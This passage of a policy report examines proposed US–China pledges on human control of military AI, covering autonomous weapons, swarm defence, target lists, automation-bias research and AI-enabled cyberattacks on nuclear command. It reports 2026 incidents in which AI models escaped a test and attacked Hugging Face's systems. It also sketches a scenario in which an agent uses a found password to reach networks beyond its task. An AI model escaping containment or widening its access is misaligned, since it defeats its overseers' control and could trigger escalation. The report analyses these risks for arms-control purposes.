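A loitering munition is a small armed aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Under the directive, its classification depends on how precisely the operator chose the target. A particular formation of tanks counts as a target that a person has selected, but a particular model of tank does not. A munition that hunts for any radar of a certain type is therefore autonomous and needs senior approval, while one sent after a radar that the operator has already located is not autonomous and does not need that approval. China's tests do not make this distinction. Under those tests, it matters that someone can usually call the munition back, that it looks for one kind of object,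 and that it does not rewrite its own software. If jamming cuts the radio link, however, nobody can suspend it, and it fits neither of China's two classes.

A single order can cover many attacks. If a commander sends 200 drones against one tank formation, the swarm can count as semi-autonomous even though the drones divide the tanks among themselves, and no senior official has to review it. Neither the directive nor China's papers limit the number of weapons per order. A supervisor might be able to stop the whole swarm but could hardly judge each attack, because 200 strikes within ten minutes would leave three seconds for each.

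Bessent's remarks are hardest to apply to this case, because an attack by 200 drones could well be a major military action. If AI must not be autonomous in such actions, letting the drones choose among targets may break the rule. But Bessent also described the rule as a ban on launching a major operation without a human involved, and the commander's one order would satisfy that version. The stricter version would forbid something the Pentagon's directive allows.

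The two countries agree most firmly on the ship's missile defence. Missiles can arrive too fast and in numbers too large for a sailor to approve each shot, so the Pentagon exempts supervised defences of this kind from senior review if they fire at equipment, not people. China's criteria also do not prohibit such defences, because the crew can switch them off. A literal promise that humans will be involved in "any" military decision, as Bessent first put it, would rule them out, and neither navy is likely to accept that.

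A person makes every decision on the target list but may control very little. At twenty seconds a name, an operator gets through 180 names an hour. The directive's rules for autonomous weapons do not apply to the software because it does not fire, and because an operator picks each target, the weapon then used is semi-autonomous at most. Under the Pentagon's ethical principles, personnel should still use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" with AI, but the principles set no minimum time or amount of evidence. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system itself, which would close part of this gap. Under the existing US and Chinese rules, this case raises the fewest questions, although it may involve the least real human judgment.

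### Does approval amount to control?

Whether 20 seconds is enough depends on how people use a machine's advice, which experiments have measured. In the largest study in a security setting, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States and China. Participants identified aircraft, saw advice from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

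Horowitz and Kahn found that how far people deferred to AI depended on their experience of it, the difficulty of the task and their confidence in themselves. People with the least experience were slightly inclined to distrust AI. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too heavily, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. A short course on AI could therefore leave an officer more trusting than no course would, which is a problem for a standard that relies on training.

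A second study from 2024, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, more closely resembled the target list example. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or allies, then saw one again without its mark. They decided whether to strike it and heard a robot's opinion before making a final choice. The robot's opinions were random, but participants reversed their decision in most cases when it disagreed. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent before the robot's advice to about 50 percent after it, the level expected by chance.

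These participants were members of the public and students, not trained officers, and nobody's life depended on their answers. Real targeting teams also have more information than a briefly shown image. Evidence from the field suggests that training and routine matter a great deal. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and a US Navy aircraft over Iraq, killing three airmen, though the crews could have intervened. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), Kahn and two colleagues at Georgetown University compared how the Army runs Patriot with how the Navy runs Aegis, its air-defence system for ships. They attributed much of the difference in risk to how each service trains its crews and how much it leaves to the machine.

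Human approval can amount to control, but a click alone is poor evidence of it. A reviewer needs time, a source of information other than the machine, and a real chance to say no without penalty. The Pentagon's directive addresses part of this for weapons by requiring training and displays that operators can understand. China's five tests don't address it, since they cover only whether a human is absent. A careful reviewer and a tired one who accepts every name would both satisfy a joint promise that a human will be "involved".

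### A shared definition

Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who takes part in the unofficial dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, has asked the US and Chinese governments to define "meaningful human control" together. According to AsiaOne, Jiang is concerned that both countries could otherwise use the same language to justify different levels of machine autonomy. The four cases support this concern, but they also reveal another problem, which is that both sides' standards allow the target list.

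Jiang (2025), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, recommends that before the United States and China seek a common definition of "human control", they hold exchanges at all levels on how each understands the term and what it does to maintain such control. Jiang concedes that this will be hard because scholars know little about how far armed forces already use AI, which makes it difficult to say what meaningful control would consist of. One government might have to reveal how it uses a system before the other could judge whether a definition covered it.

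Jiang's brief also raises the question of who should have control. On nuclear weapons, Jiang describes the aim as stopping "other people or machines" from making unauthorized decisions, so that national leaders keep absolute control. The Pentagon's standard for other weapons focuses on the judgment of commanders and operators. If Beijing applied the nuclear idea to conventional weapons, a swarm that did exactly what the leadership ordered would count as fully under human control, even if no officer in the field could question the order. American officials could sign the same commitment and take it to mean that commanders and operators must exercise their own judgment.

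Experts on both sides have done some of the groundwork in parallel glossaries, which the Brookings Institution (2024) published in August 2024 and extended in March 2025 and January 2026. The American glossary's definition of meaningful human control has three parts. Operators must make informed and conscious decisions about using weapons. They must have enough information to ensure that their actions are lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the situation. The weapon's makers must also have designed and tested it, and the armed forces must have trained its users, so that people can control it effectively. This definition comes from an earlier paper by Horowitz and Paul Scharre and is more demanding than either government's standard. Approving a target every 20 seconds would probably not meet it, unless someone had already examined the evidence more carefully.

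Each team wrote its own entries, so the glossaries do not provide a shared definition. The American glossary states that none of its entries is official. Its entry on human judgment repeats the directive's phrase without explaining "appropriate". Another heading lists six steps in a chain of decision: identifying a target, confirming it, authorizing action, confirming the decision, ending the task and resetting it. The American entries under that heading define several terms for finding and checking targets but none for authorizing or ending an attack, the two steps that matter most for human control.

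Breaking the chain into steps is still useful, because a single level of control can hardly suit both a missile defence and a target list. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua suggests dividing nuclear weapon systems and conflict scenarios into steps of deployment and decision-making, and identifying the risks at each one. Sun's proposal covers only nuclear weapons, but applying the method to other military systems would let the required control vary with the type of system. A ship's crew might need only the power to switch off a defence, while an analyst approving a strike on a person would need time and independent evidence.

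On military questions, Sun advises the two countries to promote and deepen the principles they already share instead of rushing into substantive military talks. This advice is the best argument for vague wording, because neither military wants to describe its weapons to the other, and a precise definition would make negotiators ask which systems it outlaws. The Pentagon has used "appropriate levels of human judgment" since 2012, under three presidents, and the phrase lets officials ask for more control over some weapons than others. America's allies also differ in their wording. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional development, Britain refers to "appropriate human oversight" and NATO to "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

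Inside one government, though, an official can settle what "appropriate" means for a particular weapon, and the senior review exists partly for that purpose. Even so, Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the Pentagon for keeping the phrase from 2012 without clearing up its ambiguities, and *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that the department's definitions need updating. Nobody has the authority to decide doubtful cases between Washington and Beijing. Each government would judge its own weapons, and a pledge that neither could be caught breaking would give little reassurance.

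The Lima pledge could leave control undefined because it covered a single identifiable decision. A promise of human control over "major military actions" would leave both control and the actions undefined. The two governments could probably agree on such a promise quickly, but it would change almost nothing. They probably can't agree for now on a full definition of meaningful human control, which would have a large effect, because it would force both militaries to reveal how they choose targets.

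Their published positions already overlap on a narrower point. The Pentagon's principles require the ability to deactivate an AI system that misbehaves, and China's 2022 paper requires that people be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. The two governments could turn this into a joint promise not to use autonomous weapons that nobody can stop. Of the four cases, it would clearly restrict only a loitering munition or a swarm that had lost its radio link. That is a modest gain, but even this promise would require both armed forces to give up something they want, because the appeal of such weapons is that they keep working when the enemy jams communications.

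## AI-run cyberattacks on nuclear command systems and critical infrastructure

A promise not to let AI attack nuclear command systems on its own would extend the Lima pledge only slightly. Biden and Xi made that pledge to prevent AI from ordering a nuclear strike. If one country's AI broke into the other's warning network, it could also start a nuclear war, because the other country's leaders might come to believe that a strike was coming or that they were about to lose the ability to retaliate. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements on AI may have better prospects in the nuclear field than elsewhere.

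The Lima pledge concerns how each government handles its own weapons, while a cyber pledge would limit what each may do to the other's systems. A cyber pledge would therefore benefit the other side more and require the government making it to give up more.

### What the experts propose

Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, published in September 2026 shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, includes two proposals. According to Reuters, Brookings senior fellow Melanie Sisson argued that the United States and China should give only humans the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command, control and communications systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang proposed an explicit ban on autonomous AI attacks on nuclear command systems, with further protections for critical infrastructure such as energy, finance and health care.

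The proposals are similar on nuclear command but differ on infrastructure. Sisson applies the same rule to both kinds of target, so a president could still order an AI-enabled attack on a power grid. Jiang names the sectors, but "protections" could mean anything from requiring human approval to completely banning attacks on hospitals.

In his earlier policy brief, Jiang went further in one respect by recommending that the two governments explore commitments not to attack each other's AI systems within NC3, including by data poisoning (corrupting the data that an AI system learns from or analyzes). Such commitments would cover attacks by human hackers as well as by AI, but they might not cover attacks on parts of NC3 that contain no AI, such as a radio relay.

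A stricter pledge would forbid any use of AI to interfere with NC3, even if a president ordered it. Negotiators would no longer have to define human authorization, but they would have to decide which cyberattacks involve AI. Hackers can use AI to find software flaws and write code, so few future attacks may be carried out without it. Taken literally, the pledge could end most cyber operations against nuclear command. That prospect makes it attractive, but it is also the main reason armed forces would resist it.

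In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao suggests extending human control to other strategic systems. This is the broadest and least defined proposal. Such systems could include cyber weapons, missile defenses, anti-satellite weapons and long-range conventional missiles. Sun starts from the systems a state owns, as the Lima pledge does, whereas Sisson and Jiang start from the targets a state might attack.

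| Proposal | What it restricts | Where it applies | Could a leader still order an AI-enabled attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sisson, 2026 | AI starting a cyberattack | NC3 and strategically important infrastructure | Yes |
| Jiang, 2026 | Autonomous attacks | Nuclear command systems, with separate protections for infrastructure | Apparently yes on nuclear command; unclear on infrastructure |
| Jiang's earlier brief | Any attack, including data poisoning | AI systems within NC3 | Not on those systems |
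| Full ban on AI interference | Any use of AI to interfere | All of NC3 | No |
| Sun, 2026 | Loss of human control | "Strategic systems", not yet defined | Yes |

Sisson's rule depends on what counts as starting an attack. Suppose an officer approves an operation against the telephone companies that serve an air base. The AI agent conducting it discovers that one company also carries missile warning data, and disables that link too. The officer started the operation, but the agent chose the nuclear target. To prevent this, the rule would have to require human approval for each protected target, and operators would have to build agents that stop when they reach one.

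Neither government has publicly endorsed the September proposals, but ideas from the same unofficial dialogue have reached presidents before. According to Brookings (2025), the participants had found common ground on keeping humans in control of nuclear launches, which Biden and Xi then endorsed in Lima. Earlier work on cyberattacks had less success. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Perkovich, Levite and colleagues, 2021), a joint study by American and Chinese experts, examined the threat to nuclear command, but according to Jiang, neither government's policy reflected the points raised in the unofficial talks.

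### How an accident could look like an attack

The case for a pledge rests on the possibility that an AI agent could do something its government never ordered. A simplified example has four steps:

1. An intelligence agency sends an AI agent into a foreign telecommunications company to collect information. The agent finds a password for a connected network and uses it, because wider access helps it complete the task.
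2. The connected network carries data from missile warning sensors. Technicians there detect an intruder but cannot tell whether it is copying the data, altering them or preparing to cut the link.
3. Investigators start tracing the intrusion through hijacked computers in several countries. They need days, but the country's leaders may have only minutes.
4. The leaders assume that a rival is trying to blind them before a strike. They put their forces on alert or retaliate, and the first government, unaware of what its agent did, sees an unprovoked escalation.

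Events in 2026 made the first step much easier to believe. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its models had carried out the attack after escaping from a test, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed tests in which their models had reached the internet.

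Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in Scientific American against treating these incidents as one kind of failure. OpenAI's agents found a way out of their test environment, whereas Anthropic and Meta had accidentally connected their tests to the internet. In Martin's view, nobody was monitoring the models in any of these cases. Whether a model escapes or is connected by accident matters for prevention, but an intrusion would look much the same to the victim.

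None of these incidents involved a military network, and armed forces presumably supervise their cyber operations more closely than the laboratories supervised these tests. But an agent on a covert mission may have to work without contact because messages to its operators could reveal it. An essay in Foreign Affairs predicts that designers will build cyber agents that can evade defenses and keep going without human support, which would make them harder to find and shut down. Experts cited by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) say that even short periods of autonomy may speed up cyber operations and complicate control and attribution.

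The July attack also gives a rough idea of the third step. The two companies made their announcements days apart, in peacetime. OpenAI may have known the facts before it published them, so the interval does not measure how long the investigation took. The public learned who was responsible because OpenAI said so, but a government that found an intruder in its warning network could not count on the attacker to come forward.

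How much the delay matters depends on the crisis. Shanahan notes that leaders considering launch on warning (firing before the incoming missiles arrive) may have only minutes, while in other situations they may have days or weeks. Jiang reports that some Chinese experts believe a policy of never using nuclear weapons first relieves much of this time pressure. A state can wait for its investigators if it is content to absorb an attack and retaliate later, but it has less reason to wait if it fears losing its weapons in a first strike.

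A president would be unlikely to start a nuclear war over a hacked computer alone. The danger comes when the intrusion coincides with other alarming signs, such as a conventional war over Taiwan or an unexplained missile warning. Schneider (2026), in the Texas National Security Review, finds that cyberattacks are most likely to cause escalation when they exploit trust in data to degrade decision-making. Once technicians have found an intruder in a warning network, leaders may distrust its data whether it shows incoming missiles or none.

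Xiao Qian of Tsinghua considers the tendency to mistake system failures for hostile intent an underappreciated danger of AI. Automated defenses could make it worse. In a case Jiang describes, one country's defensive AI responds to suspicious activity, and the other country takes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone has worked out what happened. This could happen even if both systems worked as their designers intended.

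Sisson's pledge alone would not prevent this, because a government cannot keep a promise about an agent it has lost control of. Its practical value would come from the steps each government took to keep it, such as limiting where agents may operate and building in a reliable way to stop them. The pledge might also make a government's denial that it had ordered an attack slightly more believable, but a government that had ordered one could make the same denial. The victim would need some evidence, perhaps the agent's instructions or activity records, which the attacker would be reluctant to hand over.

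### Where nuclear command ends

A ban on attacking nuclear command systems also requires both sides to know which systems those are. Entanglement, the sharing of sensors, networks or launchers between nuclear and conventional forces, makes this difficult. It also means that an attack on one force may look like an attack on the other.

America's missile warning satellites would detect a nuclear attack on the United States, but they also detect conventional missiles. In January 2020 they helped warn American troops in Iraq that Iranian ballistic missiles were on the way. In a war over Taiwan, China would have a conventional military reason to disrupt the satellites' ground stations, since the same warnings would help American missile defenses protect bases and ships. If it did, Washington might conclude that China was blinding it before a nuclear strike.

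China's DF-26 missile can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead and can reach the American base on Guam. The United States would want to disrupt the networks that direct conventional DF-26s, but Beijing could see an intrusion there as an attempt to disarm its nuclear forces. Chinese experts already debate how far conventional weapons aided by AI threaten those forces, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Part of the concern is that AI could make mobile missile launchers easier to track, and a state that doubts its launchers will survive has more reason to use them early in a crisis (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025, *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*).

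The two governments could try to settle the boundary by exchanging lists, but a list of NC3 network connections would show the other side where to look for weaknesses, and anything missing from it might seem open to attack. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists since 1992 under an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations, but their lists cover facilities such as reactors, which a foreign satellite can usually find anyway. A list of NC3 connections would also go out of date as the United States modernizes its NC3, an effort that the Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) calls long overdue.

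A general description such as "nuclear command systems" would keep the details secret but leave each attacker to judge what it covered. Careful planners could avoid anything that might carry nuclear messages, but this would put many conventional systems off limits because, as Jiang notes, NC3 may be widely distributed and include civilian and dual-use equipment. Satellite internet services further blur the boundary between nuclear and conventional systems by connecting space systems to ordinary computer networks. Jiang recommends that the two countries explore how to identify and avoid the shared points where an attack could cause a misunderstanding, but does not explain how they could do so without revealing those points.

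Each government would also have an incentive to draw the boundary in its own favor. The United States would like China to treat the warning satellites as nuclear systems, which would protect them in a conventional war. China could make the same claim for the DF-26 networks. Accepting both claims would require each side to give up conventional targets that its planners consider important, while rejecting both would leave the systems most likely to cause confusion out of the pledge.

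Sisson's version would work better than a complete ban when it is unclear which systems are protected. A planner who mistook a protected system for an unprotected one would violate a ban, but Sisson's rule only requires planners to refer doubtful cases to a human with the authority to decide. The two governments could therefore define protected systems broadly without giving up the right to attack them, although the victim of an attack would still not know whether a human had approved it.

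### Spying, warning and war plans

Even a well-defined pledge would affect networks that both governments want to enter. Access to a rival's command system may give advance notice of an attack and can also provide a way to stop missiles before they leave the ground, which American planners call "left of launch". Jiang describes this as a long-standing American strategy that uses cyber operations and electronic warfare. Jiang reports that Chinese experts also fear Washington could use "hunt forward" operations, in which US teams look for hostile activity on other countries' networks, to prepare broader attacks on China.

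American officials have the same fear about critical infrastructure. US agencies said in 2024 that a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of energy, water and transport operators so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. China denies responsibility. CSIS's *Red Kraken* used a wargame about American transport networks to test the possible effects of AI agents. The attacking team concentrated on West Coast ports in its first move and disrupted them for about three to five days, while rail and aviation kept running. This result depended on the game's rules and the players' choices, so it does not predict the effects of a real attack. It does illustrate why a military might want such an option, since an army needs civilian ports to move its equipment.

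Most of an intrusion looks the same whether its purpose is spying or attack. In both cases the intruder steals a password, moves through the network and hides a way back in. A spy then copies files, while an attacker deletes them or shuts down equipment. The defender can see the access but not its purpose, and the intruder can later use the same access for the other purpose.

A pledge against attacks would therefore leave much of the defender's problem unsolved, because it would still allow spying, and any spy in the warning network could be preparing an attack. A pledge against all intrusion would be easier to judge, since any intrusion would violate it, but both governments would have to give up a valuable source of intelligence, and neither has shown any interest in doing that. Sisson's proposal avoids this conflict by restricting only who may start an attack, which probably makes it the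 most acceptable to both militaries. But it would also let human spies, and even AI agents that only collect information, keep entering the network where a misunderstanding would be most dangerous.

The two governments could go slightly further without banning espionage by promising not to send autonomous AI agents into nuclear command networks for any purpose. Spying there would be left to people who control each step. The governments would give up some speed and scale, but the remaining intrusions would at least be deliberate. An agent might still enter such a network without recognizing it, because the network's boundary is uncertain.

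The two governments also seem to disagree about how serious the threat is. Washington intends to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with Beijing, according to The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*. A person familiar with earlier talks said that China's leaders seemed overconfident in the protection of their internet firewall, which Beijing built mainly to control what people can read. This is an American account of Chinese thinking, and Chinese experts such as Jiang and Xiao Qian do take the danger seriously. Still, Beijing is unlikely to concede much for a cyber agreement if its leaders consider China less vulnerable than Washington does.

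People who favor talks disagree about how much the talks should try to achieve. The industry analyst Paul Triolo has suggested that the two governments define red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, among other subjects. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* replies that this is more than the next phase of the dialogue can reasonably deliver. That objection applies most strongly to a broad set of rules for cyber operations. A single sentence about who may start an attack on nuclear command would need less negotiation, as the Lima sentence did.

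### The record of the 2015 agreement

In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither the US nor the Chinese government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a commercial advantage. The agreement did not ban spying on governments or armed forces. On infrastructure, the presidents only welcomed a United Nations expert report that included a voluntary norm against intentionally damaging it.

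The evidence on compliance is mixed. Within a month of the agreement, the American security firm CrowdStrike reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had been trying to break into US technology and drug companies since the day after it was reached. In June 2016 another American firm, FireEye, reported that successful intrusions by groups based in China had fallen sharply, starting in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye also linked the decline to Xi's reorganization of the armed forces, public exposure of Chinese hacking, and American pressure, including criminal charges against five Chinese officers in May 2014.

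A fall in detected intrusions could also mean the hackers had become more selective or better at hiding. By November 2018, Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency (NSA), was saying that China had gone well beyond the limits of the agreement. The following month, the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with a long campaign of commercial hacking in association with China's Ministry of State Security. China's Foreign Ministry rejected the charges and said the government had never taken part in or supported the theft of trade secrets.

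The agreement probably contributed to a temporary reduction in one kind of hacking. The timing makes it impossible to separate the effect of the promise from the effects of the threat of sanctions and of changes inside China. The later American accusations are detailed, but they come from one of the parties.

Each side interprets the 2015 record to fit its existing view. American officials treat it as a warning that Beijing will break a promise once the pressure eases. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, goes much further and contends that China favors arms control for AI because it intends to cheat while the United States obeys the rules. The 2015 record cannot prove that claim about China's motives. China Books Review's *Before parity* proposes a more practical approach, with mutual restraint on civilian infrastructure and deeper engagement only if China's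 conduct in cyberspace measurably changes.

China officially maintains that it kept the 2015 agreement and that the United States is the greater offender. Jiang notes that in October 2025 the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of attacking China's National Time Service Center over several years, beginning in 2022. The agreement would not have barred such an operation, because it did not cover espionage for national security. In Beijing's view, the agreement restricted the kind of hacking Washington complained about most and left American intelligence agencies free to continue.

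The record is a better guide to a promise to stay out of ports and power grids than to Sisson's rule. Commercial theft benefited Chinese companies, which gave China a reason to break its promise. Access to ports and power grids would be useful in a war, so both governments would be tempted to break a promise to stay out of them. Neither government gains from an AI agent that attacks a nuclear warning network without orders, so both have a reason to keep Sisson's rule even if they distrust each other. However, outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether they were keeping it. CrowdStrike and FireEye could count intrusions because they worked for the companies under attack, and no private firm is likely to publish a similar count for nuclear command.

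## Conventional autonomous weapons

On 11 November 2023, four days before Biden and Xi met near San Francisco, the South China Morning Post reported that the two presidents were "poised to pledge a ban" on AI in autonomous weapons such as drones and in the control of nuclear warheads. The word "ban" surprised the experts interviewed for Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023), since neither government had shown any sign of accepting a binding limit on its use of AI. After the meeting, Biden announced only that experts from both countries would discuss AI's risks and safety. A year later in Lima, the presidents made a narrower promise about nuclear weapons than the newspaper had predicted, and they have published none about drones.

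Joe Wang, a former official at the State Department and the National Security Council, told Breaking Defense that even "the craziest dictator" could probably agree to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons, but that with conventional weapons "it gets a little murkier". Since then, the US and Chinese militaries have both given autonomous weapons a larger place in their plans, which has made a commitment to human control of these weapons harder to reach.

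### What autonomy offers an army

A remotely piloted drone needs a radio link to send its camera's picture to the pilot and receive the pilot's commands. Jammers disrupt that link with radio noise. Pilots often lose the picture near the end of the flight, because defenders put jammers beside the things they want to protect and because hills and buildings block the signal when the drone flies low. Jamming is much less effective if software can finish the flight.

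Ukraine has tried this on a large scale. The pilot selects a vehicle on the screen, the software locks on to its image, and the drone steers itself over the last few hundred meters. In a CSIS study, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar (2025) estimated that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army uses fewer than two drones per hit instead of nearly seven. These are wartime estimates, not results from controlled trials, but even half the gain would give any army a strong reason to adopt the technology.

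In these attacks a person still chooses the target, so the Pentagon would class such a drone as semi-autonomous. The war in Ukraine has shown that drones are useful for striking targets a person has chosen, but it has provided much less evidence about drones that choose their own. Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, say drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but not in large numbers.

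Human control is harder to maintain in defense against swarms, because the defender cannot choose the pace. Suppose 60 drones approach a base at 40 meters per second and the radar detects them 4 kilometers away. They arrive in 100 seconds. An operator who needs five seconds to check each one can approve 20 shots, which leaves 40 drones. Two more operators could handle the rest, but the attacker can send more drones, which are cheaper than trained crews.

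Cheap weapons in large numbers would matter most in a war over Taiwan, because China would fight close to its own ports and airfields while the United States would have to bring most of its forces across the Pacific. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the region, told the Washington Post that he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into "an unmanned hellscape" to delay an invasion until help arrived. A thousand drones that each need a pilot require a thousand pilots and a thousand working radio links, but a few people could launch them all if the drones could find ships for themselves.

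Yuan (2026) reports in *China and AI-Military Integration* that Chinese analysts expect AI to shorten the time between seeing a target and acting on it, and to let the Chinese military "overtake on the curve". In this racing metaphor, the curve is a change in technology that makes the American lead in older weapons matter less. The United States sees autonomy as a way to make up for distance and smaller numbers, and China for a late start. Each would therefore see a limit that was equal on paper as preserving the other's advantage.

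### American and Chinese programs

Replicator, the first large American program, fell short of its target. The Pentagon announced it in August 2023 to counter China, and planned to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years. Shortly after the deadline, officials suggested that hundreds had arrived (DefenseScoop, 2025), though the exact number is classified (The Washington Times, 2025). *Move Fast and Scale*, by Kathleen Hicks, who was deputy defense secretary when Replicator was announced, and Aaron Sherman, her speechwriter, draws lessons for reform from the initiative. The Pentagon dissolved Replicator in late 2025 and moved its work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, according to an opinion article in Defense One (2026).

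The Pentagon's budget requests then grew quickly. For fiscal year 2026 it sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for defenses against drones. For 2027 it sought $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and supplying forces under attack, and another $21 billion for munitions, counter-drone technology and advanced aircraft, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). The new group's budget line would rise from $225.9 million to up to $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much.

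That last comparison exaggerates the change. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the 2027 request brings all unmanned efforts under one heading, including purchases, training and maintenance that other offices used to pay for. The roughly fourfold rise from $13.4 billion to $53.6 billion is a better guide, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same spending.

Senators supported buying drones but questioned how the administration planned to pay for them. The administration wanted $350 billion of its $1.5 trillion defense request to pass through reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve spending by a simple majority. *‘A terrible risk’* (Novelly, 2026) reported that senior senators doubted in June that this would work. The Senate Appropriations Committee instead moved nearly $69 billion of the one-time requests into the regular budget. Its *Explanatory Statement for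 the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists drones among the areas that need steady increases and cannot rely on "one-time infusions of cash alone".

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a permanent command for these forces, the Autonomous Warfare Command, on 30 September 2026. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reports that it would be the twelfth combatant command, a headquarters that directs units from several services. On 30 November, eleven days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the two officials in charge of the project sent out its timetable. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that they plan to propose a commander by 7 January 2027 and begin operations by 1 October. The command needs a law from Congress, but the officials wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing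 powers if Congress did not pass one. The mission statement that Vincent quotes covers speed, scale and cost but not human control, though a one-page schedule may not be the place for it.

China does not publish a separate figure for spending on drones or autonomy, only a total defense budget of about 1.78 trillion yuan in 2025 and 1.9 trillion in 2026. But in 2022 Xi called for faster development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces", and the PLA has made using AI one of its goals for 2027 and 2035. Yuan lists uncrewed land, air and underwater vehicles, and robot dogs that run on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In September 2025 the PLA showed uncrewed combat aircraft and large uncrewed submarines at a parade in Beijing. In January 2026 state television showed a trial in which, according to the researchers, one soldier supervised more than 200 drones.

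A parade and a television program are weak evidence of what an army can do in combat. China has not disclosed how many swarm units it has or whether their drones are allowed to choose targets without an order. American planners therefore have to guess, and they have strong reason to overestimate the threat rather than underestimate it.

### Declarations, summits and votes

Outside their bilateral talks, the two governments have had many chances to endorse common language on military AI. The table shows how each responded to the main texts before the Geneva conference of November 2026.

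| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Wrote it | Has not joined |
| Call to action, summit in The Hague, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Blueprint for action, summit in Seoul, 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Principles, summit in A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, 2023 | For | Abstained |
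| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, 2025 | Against | Abstained |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, 2025 | Against | Did not vote for it |

The Political Declaration is a set of voluntary principles for all military AI, from weapons to logistics software. Forty-five other countries had joined by November 2023 and 54 by May 2026, according to the Center for a New American Security article *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026). Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told Breaking Defense that China resists the term "responsible" as politically charged and wants to counter American leadership in setting the rules. China may thus object as much to American authorship as to the content. If so, it might accept a text that the two governments wrote together, even though it has not signed the American one.

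The record of summits on military AI is less encouraging. In The Hague, both countries endorsed a short, general call to action. In Seoul, the United States endorsed the result but China did not. In A Coruña, neither country endorsed the summit's principles, which 35 of the 85 countries present accepted.

At the UN, the United States has changed its position more than China has. The 2023 resolution only asked the secretary-general to collect views on autonomous weapons and write a report. It passed in committee by 164 votes to five, with eight abstentions. The United States voted for it but warned that the General Assembly should not undercut the expert talks in Geneva. It supported a follow-up in 2024, then voted against the 2025 text after Trump returned to office. That year it also opposed the resolution on nuclear command, a broader text on AI in the systems around the decision to use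 nuclear weapons, even though it had already accepted human control over the decision itself. Its support for a narrow commitment may therefore not extend to broader ones.

### The Geneva decision of 21 November 2026

The main forum for rules on these weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a result. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". By September 2026 more than 70 states considered the draft a good enough basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In November a review conference had to decide whether to start negotiations.

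*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened during the week. Most states initially supported negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon the proposal was for a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates understood. Overnight this became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning the draft still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were gone by half past three. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and have until 2028 to do it. According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), the resulting rules could be binding or optional.

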